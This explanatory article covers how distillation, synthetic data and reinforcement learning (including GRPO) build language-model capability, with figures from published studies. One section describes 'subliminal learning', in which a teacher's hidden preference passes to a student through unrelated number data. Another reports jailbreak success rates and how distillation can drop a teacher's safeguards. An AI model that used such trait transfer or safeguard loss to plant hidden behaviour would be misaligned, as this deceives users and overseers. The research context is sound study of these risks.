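# Distillation, reinforcement learning and synthetic data as routes to frontier AI capability

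## What are distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning?

Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning are three ways of making a language model more capable than human text alone would make it. In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Synthetic data, the loosest of the terms, covers any training data that a model wrote, rewrote, filtered or scored. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models at a given time, use all three, often in the same project. Distillation has also become a political issue, because American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

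### How a language model is built

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve these probabilities by some measure.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, commonly trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent commercial systems train on hundreds to thousands of tokens per weight, although about 20 would make the best use of the training compute. Developers accept this inefficiency because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The resulting model writes fluently but is not yet much use as an assistant.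 Asked for a poem about autumn leaves, it may well continue with a list of further writing assignments, since a web page containing that request might do the same.

The next stage is midtraining, which has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the name to an OpenAI job advertisement from mid-2024. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is any phase between pretraining and the final stages that uses less data than pretraining but more than the later stages, and a larger share of code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds reasoning and the handling of long documents to the abilities that developers build at this stage.

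Post-training comes next and has two main parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict each response token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and learns from their scores. Modern post-training involves many rounds of both, so the two don't follow a strict order.

Reinforcement learning therefore comes late in training. Distillation is most visible at supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where a teacher's responses replace human ones, though a developer can also use a teacher's text in earlier stages. Synthetic data is used at every stage. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert describes models writing prompts, completing them, judging which of two answers is better and verifying answers for reinforcement learning.

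### Distillation as its inventors defined it

Averaging the predictions of many separately trained networks improves accuracy, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training one small network to reproduce their averaged predictions. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already done something similar, and the 2015 paper generalised the method and named it distillation.

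The probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers contain a good deal of information about how it generalises. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. The teacher's whole set of probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues called soft targets, keeps this information, whereas an ordinary label ("BMW") discards it.

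One difficulty is that a confident teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a setting called temperature. A network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Normally the temperature $T$ is 1. Raising it flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities visible. Teacher and student both use the raised temperature during training, and the student goes back to 1 afterwards. With $q_i$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_i$ for the student's, the student minimises

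$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

This loss is smallest when the two distributions match. If the developer also knows the correct answers, it helps to add the usual loss on the correct label, at temperature 1 and with a considerably lower weight. The first loss must then be multiplied by $T^2$, because its gradients scale as $1/T^2$. For a language model, the same sum runs over the whole vocabulary at every position in the text (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

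Hinton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single number that had made it answer "3" too rarely. They tuned that correction on the test set itself, which somewhat inflates the result. The student had learned to recognise 3s from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

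### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, "cold", "fever" and "piano", and the text so far reads "The child stayed home with a". The teacher and a half-trained student assign the probabilities below. At temperature 1, a training step pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push, given the full distribution | Push, given only the sampled word "cold" |
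|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.50 |
| fever | 0.39 | 0.20 | +0.19 | −0.20 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.29 | −0.30 |

With the full distribution, the student learns that "fever" is a good continuation and "piano" is not. With only the sampled word, the target is 1 for "cold" and 0 for everything else, so "fever" and "piano" count as equally wrong and the training step wrongly lowers the probability of "fever". At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities would be about 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07, which gives the unlikely word more weight in training.

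Sampled words carry the same information as the full distribution in the long run, but with much more noise. If the teacher continued the same sentence many times, "fever" would come up in 39 cases out of 100, and the pushes would average out to those in the full-distribution column. Real training text rarely repeats an opening, so the student usually gets only one sample for each.

### What a paying customer receives

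White-box distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for each token. This normally requires the teacher's weights. Developers have the weights of their own models, and anyone can freely download those of an open-weight model. DistilBERT, a well-known compressed language model, was made this way. *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reports that it has 40% fewer parameters than its teacher and loses 3% of the accuracy. Black-box distillation uses only the text that the teacher returns.

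Customers of a closed model are mostly in the black-box position. Their software sends requests through an API, a paid interface, and receives text. Some APIs also return token probabilities, called "logprobs", but this is becoming rarer at the frontier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has never returned them, and its developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the field as "always empty". Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro, according to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A developer posting as J_Kvt asked on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug and was told that the system was working as intended.

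OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, is a partial exception. According to *Create chat completion*, its reference page for programmers, users can request probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support varies by model. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got probabilities from some GPT-5 versions, server errors from others, and in some cases a message that reasoning models do not support them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of the 710 working endpoints tested (23%) on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned any probabilities.

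A customer could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the model to continue the same text many times. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes doing this with up to 16 samples for each opening, though to check whether one model derives from another. Training a student this way looks prohibitively expensive, since the customer would have to pay for many samples at every position of every text. Matching probabilities token by token also requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies generally don't.

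So the customer simply sends prompts, saves the responses and runs SFT on them. This is mathematically related to distillation. Matching the teacher's distribution over whole responses would require summing over every possible response, which is intractable. If one response from the teacher is used in place of the entire distribution, the loss reduces to $-\log p(\text{response})$, which Lambert's derivation shows is the SFT loss. The formula is the same whether a person or a model wrote the response.

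Current models write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working before an answer. A student's developer wants this part of the teacher's text most, but many providers now hide it or return only a summary.

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers object to calling all training on a model's outputs distillation. The security researcher who blogs as addxorrol reserves the word for training that uses the teacher's token probabilities and proposes "training on model output" for the rest. This objection is partly political. Followers can catch up cheaply by using a leader's published outputs, and in addxorrol's view the phrase "distillation attack" was coined to make this inconvenient feature of the AI business sound like a crime. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, objects more mildly, accepting that most people now use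 the broad sense but calling "synthetic data" a better description of the practice.

Companies, officials and the press use the broad sense. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) use the technical-sounding term "knowledge distillation" for data gathered through APIs and resellers. Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026), on the trade site ITPro, introduces the subject as the copying of frontier models.

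People who reserve the term "distillation" for the 2015 method are right that API customers seldom get what that method needs. The history supports their definition less. Song and Zheng trace training on teacher-written responses, under the name of sequence-level distillation, to work by Kim and Rush in 2016, long before the arguments about Chinese laboratories. Using the term broadly, and dividing it into white-box and black-box distillation, keeps the distinction that the narrow definition makes.

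Anthropic and the three agencies call distillation a legitimate method, and Anthropic says that frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into cheaper ones. They object to unauthorized distillation, which breaks the provider's terms or access rules, whatever the technique. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses its own term, "adversarial distillation", only for use of another model's outputs or reasoning that is both systematic and unauthorized.

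### Learning from a check, and learning from machine-made text

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, scored by a check such as a correct answer or a passed software test. An older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's preferences between answers. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the task setting, with its tools and grader, is called an environment. The model produces many rollouts for a problem, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to favour the successful ones. addxorrol estimates that a model that succeeds 1% of the time needs hundreds or thousands of rollouts to produce a reasonable variety of solutions. A model that never succeeds gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce, so developers often begin with a cold start, a round of SFT on example solutions. A common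 measure of performance is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Most of the computing power is used to generate rollouts, which, Interconnects stresses, must come from the model being trained rather than from another model.

Lambert defines synthetic data as any training data "generated in some part from another AI model", a definition he acknowledges is very broad. *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* also counts the output of simulated environments. The two main methods it names are distillation from a stronger model and self-improvement, in which a model trains on its own output. Black-box distillation is therefore one way to produce synthetic data. Public synthetic datasets have grown from roughly 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca, an early set from 2023, to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025. Frontier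 laboratories still treat their collections of human preference data as a competitive advantage.

These methods differ in the signal the model receives. Suppose a student is learning to solve a mathematics problem in 1,000 tokens. If it trains on a teacher's solution, it gets 1,000 tokens to imitate. These tokens are off-policy, meaning that something else wrote them, and they offer no guidance for the mistakes the student makes when it works alone. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution itself and a teacher scores each token. The student then gets 1,000 scores on its own work, each reflecting how much more probable that token is under the teacher than under the student. If a checker marks only the final answer, the student gets one score for the whole attempt and no indication of which step went wrong. That score is the smallest of these signals, but unlike the teacher's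 token scores, which measure agreement with the teacher, it measures whether the answer is right, so it can reward a solution that the teacher would never have found.

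## What does a student model learn from a teacher's outputs?

A student that trains on a teacher's text learns to predict that text, so it can pick up the teacher's style, along with any facts, steps of an argument, refusals, and habits that nobody meant to copy. Experiments since 2023 show that some of these pass to the student far more easily than others, and that what the student learns depends a good deal on what it could already do.

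### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's models and reported that the small models performed almost as well. Vicuna's developers said it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversation. The text came from about 50,000 dialogues that users had posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with Discord bots. For comparison, the researchers also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test.

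At first the imitators looked like a success. About 70 crowd workers compared their answers with ChatGPT's in blind pairs, on 255 new prompts, and rated roughly 70% of them equal or better. The benchmarks told against this. On Natural Questions, training on broad conversation made the models worse:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversation | 10 | 15 |
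| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Training on more conversations also didn't improve scores on tests of general knowledge or coding, while using a larger base model improved scores on all of the tests. Some of the drop may be due to format, since Natural Questions counts only exact matches and models trained on chat tend to answer in full sentences. Part of the gain from the targeted data may likewise come from learning to answer briefly.

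The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. That is close to the 83% rate for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of the model's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after training on only 20 million tokens. In one example, the prompt asked how one learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's list was entirely wrong. A crowd worker without a background in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

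Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it to use the abilities it already has. They acknowledged that their methods were simple. Their data contained answers with little of the reasoning behind them, and their base models were weak by the standards of just two years later.

Style is still easy to copy, but not perfectly. Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, trained Qwen and Llama students on the text of larger models from the same families and tested them on 5,000 prompts. Training brought the students' answers closer in meaning to the teachers' (from 0.79 to 0.86 on a similarity scale for Qwen). A third model, asked to pick the teacher's answer from a pair, beat chance by 16 percentage points before the Qwen student was trained and by 8 afterwards. The remaining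 differences were clearest in style and formatting, in technical questions, and in prompts that had been slightly altered.

### Reasoning traces and the DeepSeek-R1 students

From late 2024, the teacher's text began to include long reasoning traces, which users could read in models such as Google's Gemini, Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. A finished answer shows a student little about how to reach it, but with a trace the student can learn to predict each step. Writing out the steps also gives the student more computation before it answers.

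An example in Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues' *s1* (2025) shows a student using step-by-step reasoning that it would hardly have learned from a dataset of final answers alone. In the example, Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The task is to count the starting sizes up to 2024 for which Bob can force a win. The trained student works through small stacks one by one and finds that the player to move loses at 0, 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12. It identifies the pattern as 5m or 5m + 2, then counts 404 sizes of the first kind and 405 of the second, for a total of 809.

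DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller models trained on such traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of the examples were mathematics and code. Roughly 600,000 examples were solutions to reasoning problems. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and drew on the training data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The students were existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families. DeepSeek used only supervised fine-tuning on them, though it expected reinforcement learning to raise their scores substantially.

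| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
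| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |

All figures are percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and the 2024 set has 30 problems. MATH-500 has 500 easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

These students clearly learned more than the teacher's style. Even the smallest beat GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%), two leading commercial models in 2024, on AIME. But the smallest student had learned a narrow set of skills. On GPQA, which requires a lot of scientific knowledge, it scored 33.8%, compared with 49.9% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing among four options.

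Every student saw the same examples, so the fall from 72.6% to 28.9% on AIME must come from differences between the students. The smaller ones could not use everything the traces contained. The fall is also much steeper on AIME than on MATH-500. One reason may be that small differences in reliability add up over a long solution. If a solution takes 100 steps and every step has to be right, a student that gets each step right 99.7% of the time will finish 74% of its solutions, and one at 99% will finish 37%. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real traces include checks that catch some errors.

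A student's performance depends on more than its size. The Llama student with 70 billion parameters did no better at mathematics than the Qwen student with 32 billion (a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points), presumably because the two families had different pretraining. The Qwen student is also close to R1 in computation per token, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI uses the same scores to argue that distillation into small models has limits, and says it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities.

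Later work also produced a higher-scoring student of the same size. By June 2025, Guha, Marten and colleagues had trained OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter student described in *OpenThoughts* (2025). It scored 69.0% on AIME 2024, while they measured DeepSeek's 7-billion student at 51.3%. On the 2025 exam, which they hadn't used during development, the scores were 53.3% and 38.0%. Both students had only fine-tuning. Most of the difference probably came from OpenThinker3's better data, 1.2 million examples chosen after more than a thousand controlled experiments.

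### What a thousand examples can do

A model can learn to reason from 800,000 traces. In early 2025, two groups tried to find out how few would be enough, both using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the student.

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had Gemini answer them with visible reasoning traces, and selected 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Training the student on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when software extended the student's reasoning by replacing its end-of-thinking marker with the word "Wait", which often led the student to go back and find a mistake.

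*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 problems, selected from tens of millions, with solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. The student's score on the same exam rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The two papers give different starting scores for the same model because one used a single answer to each question and the other averaged over 16. A difference of a few points on a 30-question test therefore means little.

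Both groups infer that the model could already reason after pretraining and that the examples merely activated this ability. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and other results also support this inference. Only 53.6% of the Gemini solutions in the final *s1* set were correct, so the student can't have been learning mainly from right answers. A student trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3%, hardly better than one trained on the selected thousand. Guha and colleagues later tried many ways of filtering out wrong answers and found that none helped significantly.

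The best evidence comes from two comparisons by Ye and colleagues. When they trained the same student on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath, its AIME score fell to 6.5%. They also trained Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size with less mathematics and code in its pretraining, on the 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0%. These results help explain why the imitators of 2023 did so badly. They had neither long traces to learn from nor a base model that could have made much use of them.

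A few hundred examples don't bring out everything a model can do. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% after training on 800,000 examples, well above either of these results. Smaller students also seem to need more data. The 7-billion-parameter models in the OpenThoughts project rose from 14.3% to 69.0% on AIME 2024 as the dataset grew from 17,000 examples to 1.2 million, although the questions and the teacher also changed. AIME 2024 scores are themselves somewhat doubtful, because Qwen2.5 came out months after the competition and its pretraining text may have included the problems.

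"Activated" is also imprecise. Muennighoff and colleagues had the original model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still did worse than the trained student. The original model evidently could not produce the right answers reliably without the habit of working at length and checking itself. It seems that the traces taught this habit and that the model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining.

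### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

A weaker model can be a better teacher than a stronger one. Guha and colleagues compared teachers by changing only the teacher in their recipe, with 31,600 examples for each trial. Students of QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, outscored students of DeepSeek-R1 by 1.9 points in code and 2.6 in mathematics, although QwQ-32B itself scores lower than R1 on the same tests. The team used QwQ-32B as the teacher for its final dataset.

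Other projects have chosen teachers by trial. *AgentMath* (2025) compared two teachers for an 8-billion-parameter student that solves problems using code. The student scored 1.2 points higher on AIME 2024 and 1.6 points higher on AIME 2025 when it learned from the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 than when it learned from a much newer Qwen3 model. Differences this small could be due to chance.

Lambert's 2026 post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. He reports that the OpenThoughts and Olmo 3 teams have both struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model that few would expect. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models with fully public data and code. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model comes close to Qwen 3 of the same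 size after training on a sixth as many tokens, so inexperience is an unlikely reason for the team's trouble with stronger teachers. Lambert gives no measurements, so his account is best read as a practitioner's report.

The reason is not settled. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better* (2026) reports that traces from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models tend to be concise, while those from R1 tend to be more detailed. A very capable model may skip steps that a weaker student needs. An experiment in *LIMO* fits this explanation. Ye and colleagues sorted solutions to the same 500 problems into five levels by how well they explained and checked each step. Students trained on the top level scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on the bottom level.

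This matters for the argument over American models, because if a free open-weight model is as good a teacher as an expensive closed one, a developer loses less by being shut out of the closed one. But the experiments cover mathematics, code and science, where good open teachers already exist. Lambert thinks a frontier teacher is most useful when a developer enters a field where its own models are far behind, citing the physics benchmark CritPt as an example. A developer in that position needs a source of good solutions to start from.

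### Facts

A student model learns reasoning habits more readily than knowledge. A habit such as checking a result recurs in every trace, so it appears thousands of times in the training data, while a particular fact may come up once or never. In 2023 the imitation data amounted to about a thousandth of the text used in pretraining, and Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect so little text to supply the missing knowledge. They also warned that training a model on facts it has not already learned may do harm, because it learns to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the answer.

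Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall. Yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Like the crowd workers of 2023, people comparing two answers seem to miss much of what the smaller model doesn't know.

A developer can deliberately transfer facts about a subject by prompting the teacher with questions on it. The 6,000 targeted questions did this, at least in part. Covering all of a frontier model's knowledge would take a dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus.

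### Students that give the teacher's name

Some Chinese models have answered that they are Claude when a user asks who made them. This happens because a teacher's outputs sometimes contain the teacher's name, and a model trained to predict text will reproduce phrases that recur in it. Lambert takes such answers as a sign of supervised fine-tuning on text that included Claude's reasoning, since he thinks data without the reasoning would probably not have this effect.

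A model can also pick up another chatbot's name in pretraining, since the web contains a lot of chatbot output. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. This is DeepSeek's own account, but it is plausible, and it would explain how a model could name OpenAI as its maker even if DeepSeek had never sent OpenAI a request.

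The name a model gives itself is also weak evidence of how much it copied. The 2023 imitators took on ChatGPT's tone almost completely within 20 million tokens, while their knowledge did not improve at all. A name is even easier to learn than a tone, so a student could pick one up from a modest number of examples that did little for its ability. A wrong name is still a reason to look for copying, but a correct one doesn't rule it out, because a developer that has copied a great deal can train the teacher's name away. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included some on "self-cognition", which presumably means questions about the model itself.

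### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass a preference to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love cats, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining replies. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose cats unusually often.

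Cloud and colleagues found that the effect generally did not occur when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because two copies of the same network store information in the same way, so an adjustment that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also moves its weights towards the teacher's in other respects. Training a different network on the same numbers adjusts its weights differently, so it does not pick up the teacher's preference for cats.

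A year later the finding looks more fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on open-weight models, with 10,000 number sequences for each dataset. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_0$ alone and learns a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ sets how much detail the correction can hold. The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), less well at higher or lower ranks, and not at all when all the weights were trained. Llama 3.1 showed no effect at any rank.

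The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, also mattered. In one test, researchers fine-tuned a Qwen student under a system prompt that said it was ChatGPT. When they asked for its favourite animal under the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned the wolf, the animal its teacher had been told to love. Under Qwen's usual prompt, 0.9% did.

This is mildly reassuring for distillation between rival companies, whose models seldom share a base. A developer that trains a model on the outputs of an earlier version of the same model has more reason to worry. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through the company's API. OpenAI does not disclose how that fine-tuning works, and Nief and colleagues could not test whether their explanation holds for those models.

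### Refusals and other safeguards

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copy, and that dangerous abilities therefore spread without protection, but it gave no measurements. The 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their imitation models wrote less toxic text on a standard test as they were trained on more ChatGPT data, because they had learned to decline in the way ChatGPT did.

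A difference in training data helps reconcile the two claims. The 2023 dialogues were a broad sample of what people typed into ChatGPT, and they included its refusals. A developer that wants coding ability sends the teacher coding tasks, which it rarely has reason to refuse, and can filter out any refusals that occur. The student then sees few examples of refusal, even if the teacher reliably refuses harmful requests.

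DeepSeek trained the R1 students on its own model's outputs, but the version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples had been through only the first round of reinforcement learning, which concentrated on reasoning. Training for harmlessness came in a later round, so any caution in the students had to come from the general part of the data or from their own earlier training.

Training on a teacher's outputs doesn't copy safeguards that run outside the teacher model. DeepSeek runs R1 behind a separate "risk control system" that screens conversations. When Guo and colleagues tested R1 with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's training, it gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time on its own and 4.3% of the time with the screening. A student can imitate the system's refusals if any reach the training data, but whoever runs the student has to supply a new filter.

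More recent evidence on refusals is limited. Hasan's 5,000 prompts included some borderline cases for refusal, and these were not among the categories where student and teacher differed most. This only weakly supports the view that refusals transfer, because each student came from the same model family as its teacher and may have refused similar requests before distillation.

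## How does reinforcement learning work, and what does it need?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training algorithm uses the scores of a model's attempts to determine which tokens to make more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. DeepSeek still used it two years later, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Microsoft uses a modified version.

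### From scores to weight changes

The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem. A grader gives each attempt a score $R_i$, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the spread (the standard deviation):

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. An older algorithm, PPO, trained a second network to predict how well the model would do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need a second network, but it requires many attempts at every problem.

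Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the spread is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

| Correct attempts | Mean | Spread | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
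| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The rarer a success is within its group, the harder training pushes the model towards it. But when all eight attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the spread is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Training software treats this as zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempts. The same happens when all eight succeed, though that matters less because the model can already solve the problem.

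Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes a false start, training reinforces the false start along with the rest of the solution. The method works only because it uses many attempts. False starts are more common in failures than in successes, so over many groups training discourages them on balance.

GRPO also limits how far one round of training can move a token. It takes the ratio $r$ of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the attempt, and maximises the average over all tokens of

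$$\min\big(r A_i,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here "clip" keeps the ratio within the two limits. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, gives much wider limits, from 0.4 to at least 2.5. Microsoft's software adjusts the upper limit during training to keep the variety in the model's word choices roughly constant. If that variety collapses, the attempts in a group become alike and tend to get the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from.

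### Why the first successes matter most

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a success chance of 0.1% and groups of 16 attempts, this is about 1.6%, so more than 98 of every 100 groups contain no success and are wasted. With a success chance of 10%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 81%.

The argument for a cold start is that a few teacher examples can matter greatly at the start of training but little later, when the model's own successes provide most of the signal. For example, if a few hundred worked solutions from a teacher raise the model's success chance from 0.1% to 10%, the share of groups containing a success rises about fiftyfold, to 81%. If a further set of solutions raises the chance from 10% to 20%, the share rises only from 81% to 97%.

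Microsoft AI applies nearly the same test during training. Its software first generates 16 attempts at each problem and keeps the problem only if between 5% and 80% of them succeed, that is, one to twelve of them. It then generates a full group of 128 attempts at each remaining problem and keeps the group only if between 10% and 80% are correct. A problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries would almost never pass both tests.

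The calculation probably makes a teacher look more necessary than it is. A success rate of 0.1% is an average, and a real collection of problems includes some that the model already solves occasionally. Training can start on those and move to harder ones as the model improves. *Magistral* (2025), on a reasoning model from the French developer Mistral, describes adding harder problems and removing solved ones at each stage. A cold start matters most in a field where nearly all the available problems are too hard, which fits Lambert's view that a frontier teacher is most useful when a developer enters a new field.

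### Reasoning without a teacher: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested whether a model could do without a cold start. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with large-scale reinforcement learning and no supervised fine-tuning (*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, 2025). Training started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which had only been pretrained. DeepSeek used a short prompt to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers, and simple rules to score the format and the correctness of the answer.

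Guo and colleagues reported that the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to more than 70% during training, and reached 86.7% when they took the most common of many answers to each question. The model's traces also grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had shown it how to do either.

The starting score of 15.6% helps explain why this worked. If every problem had that success rate, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about 93% of the time. At least in competition mathematics, the base model was in effect already past the point where a cold start matters most.

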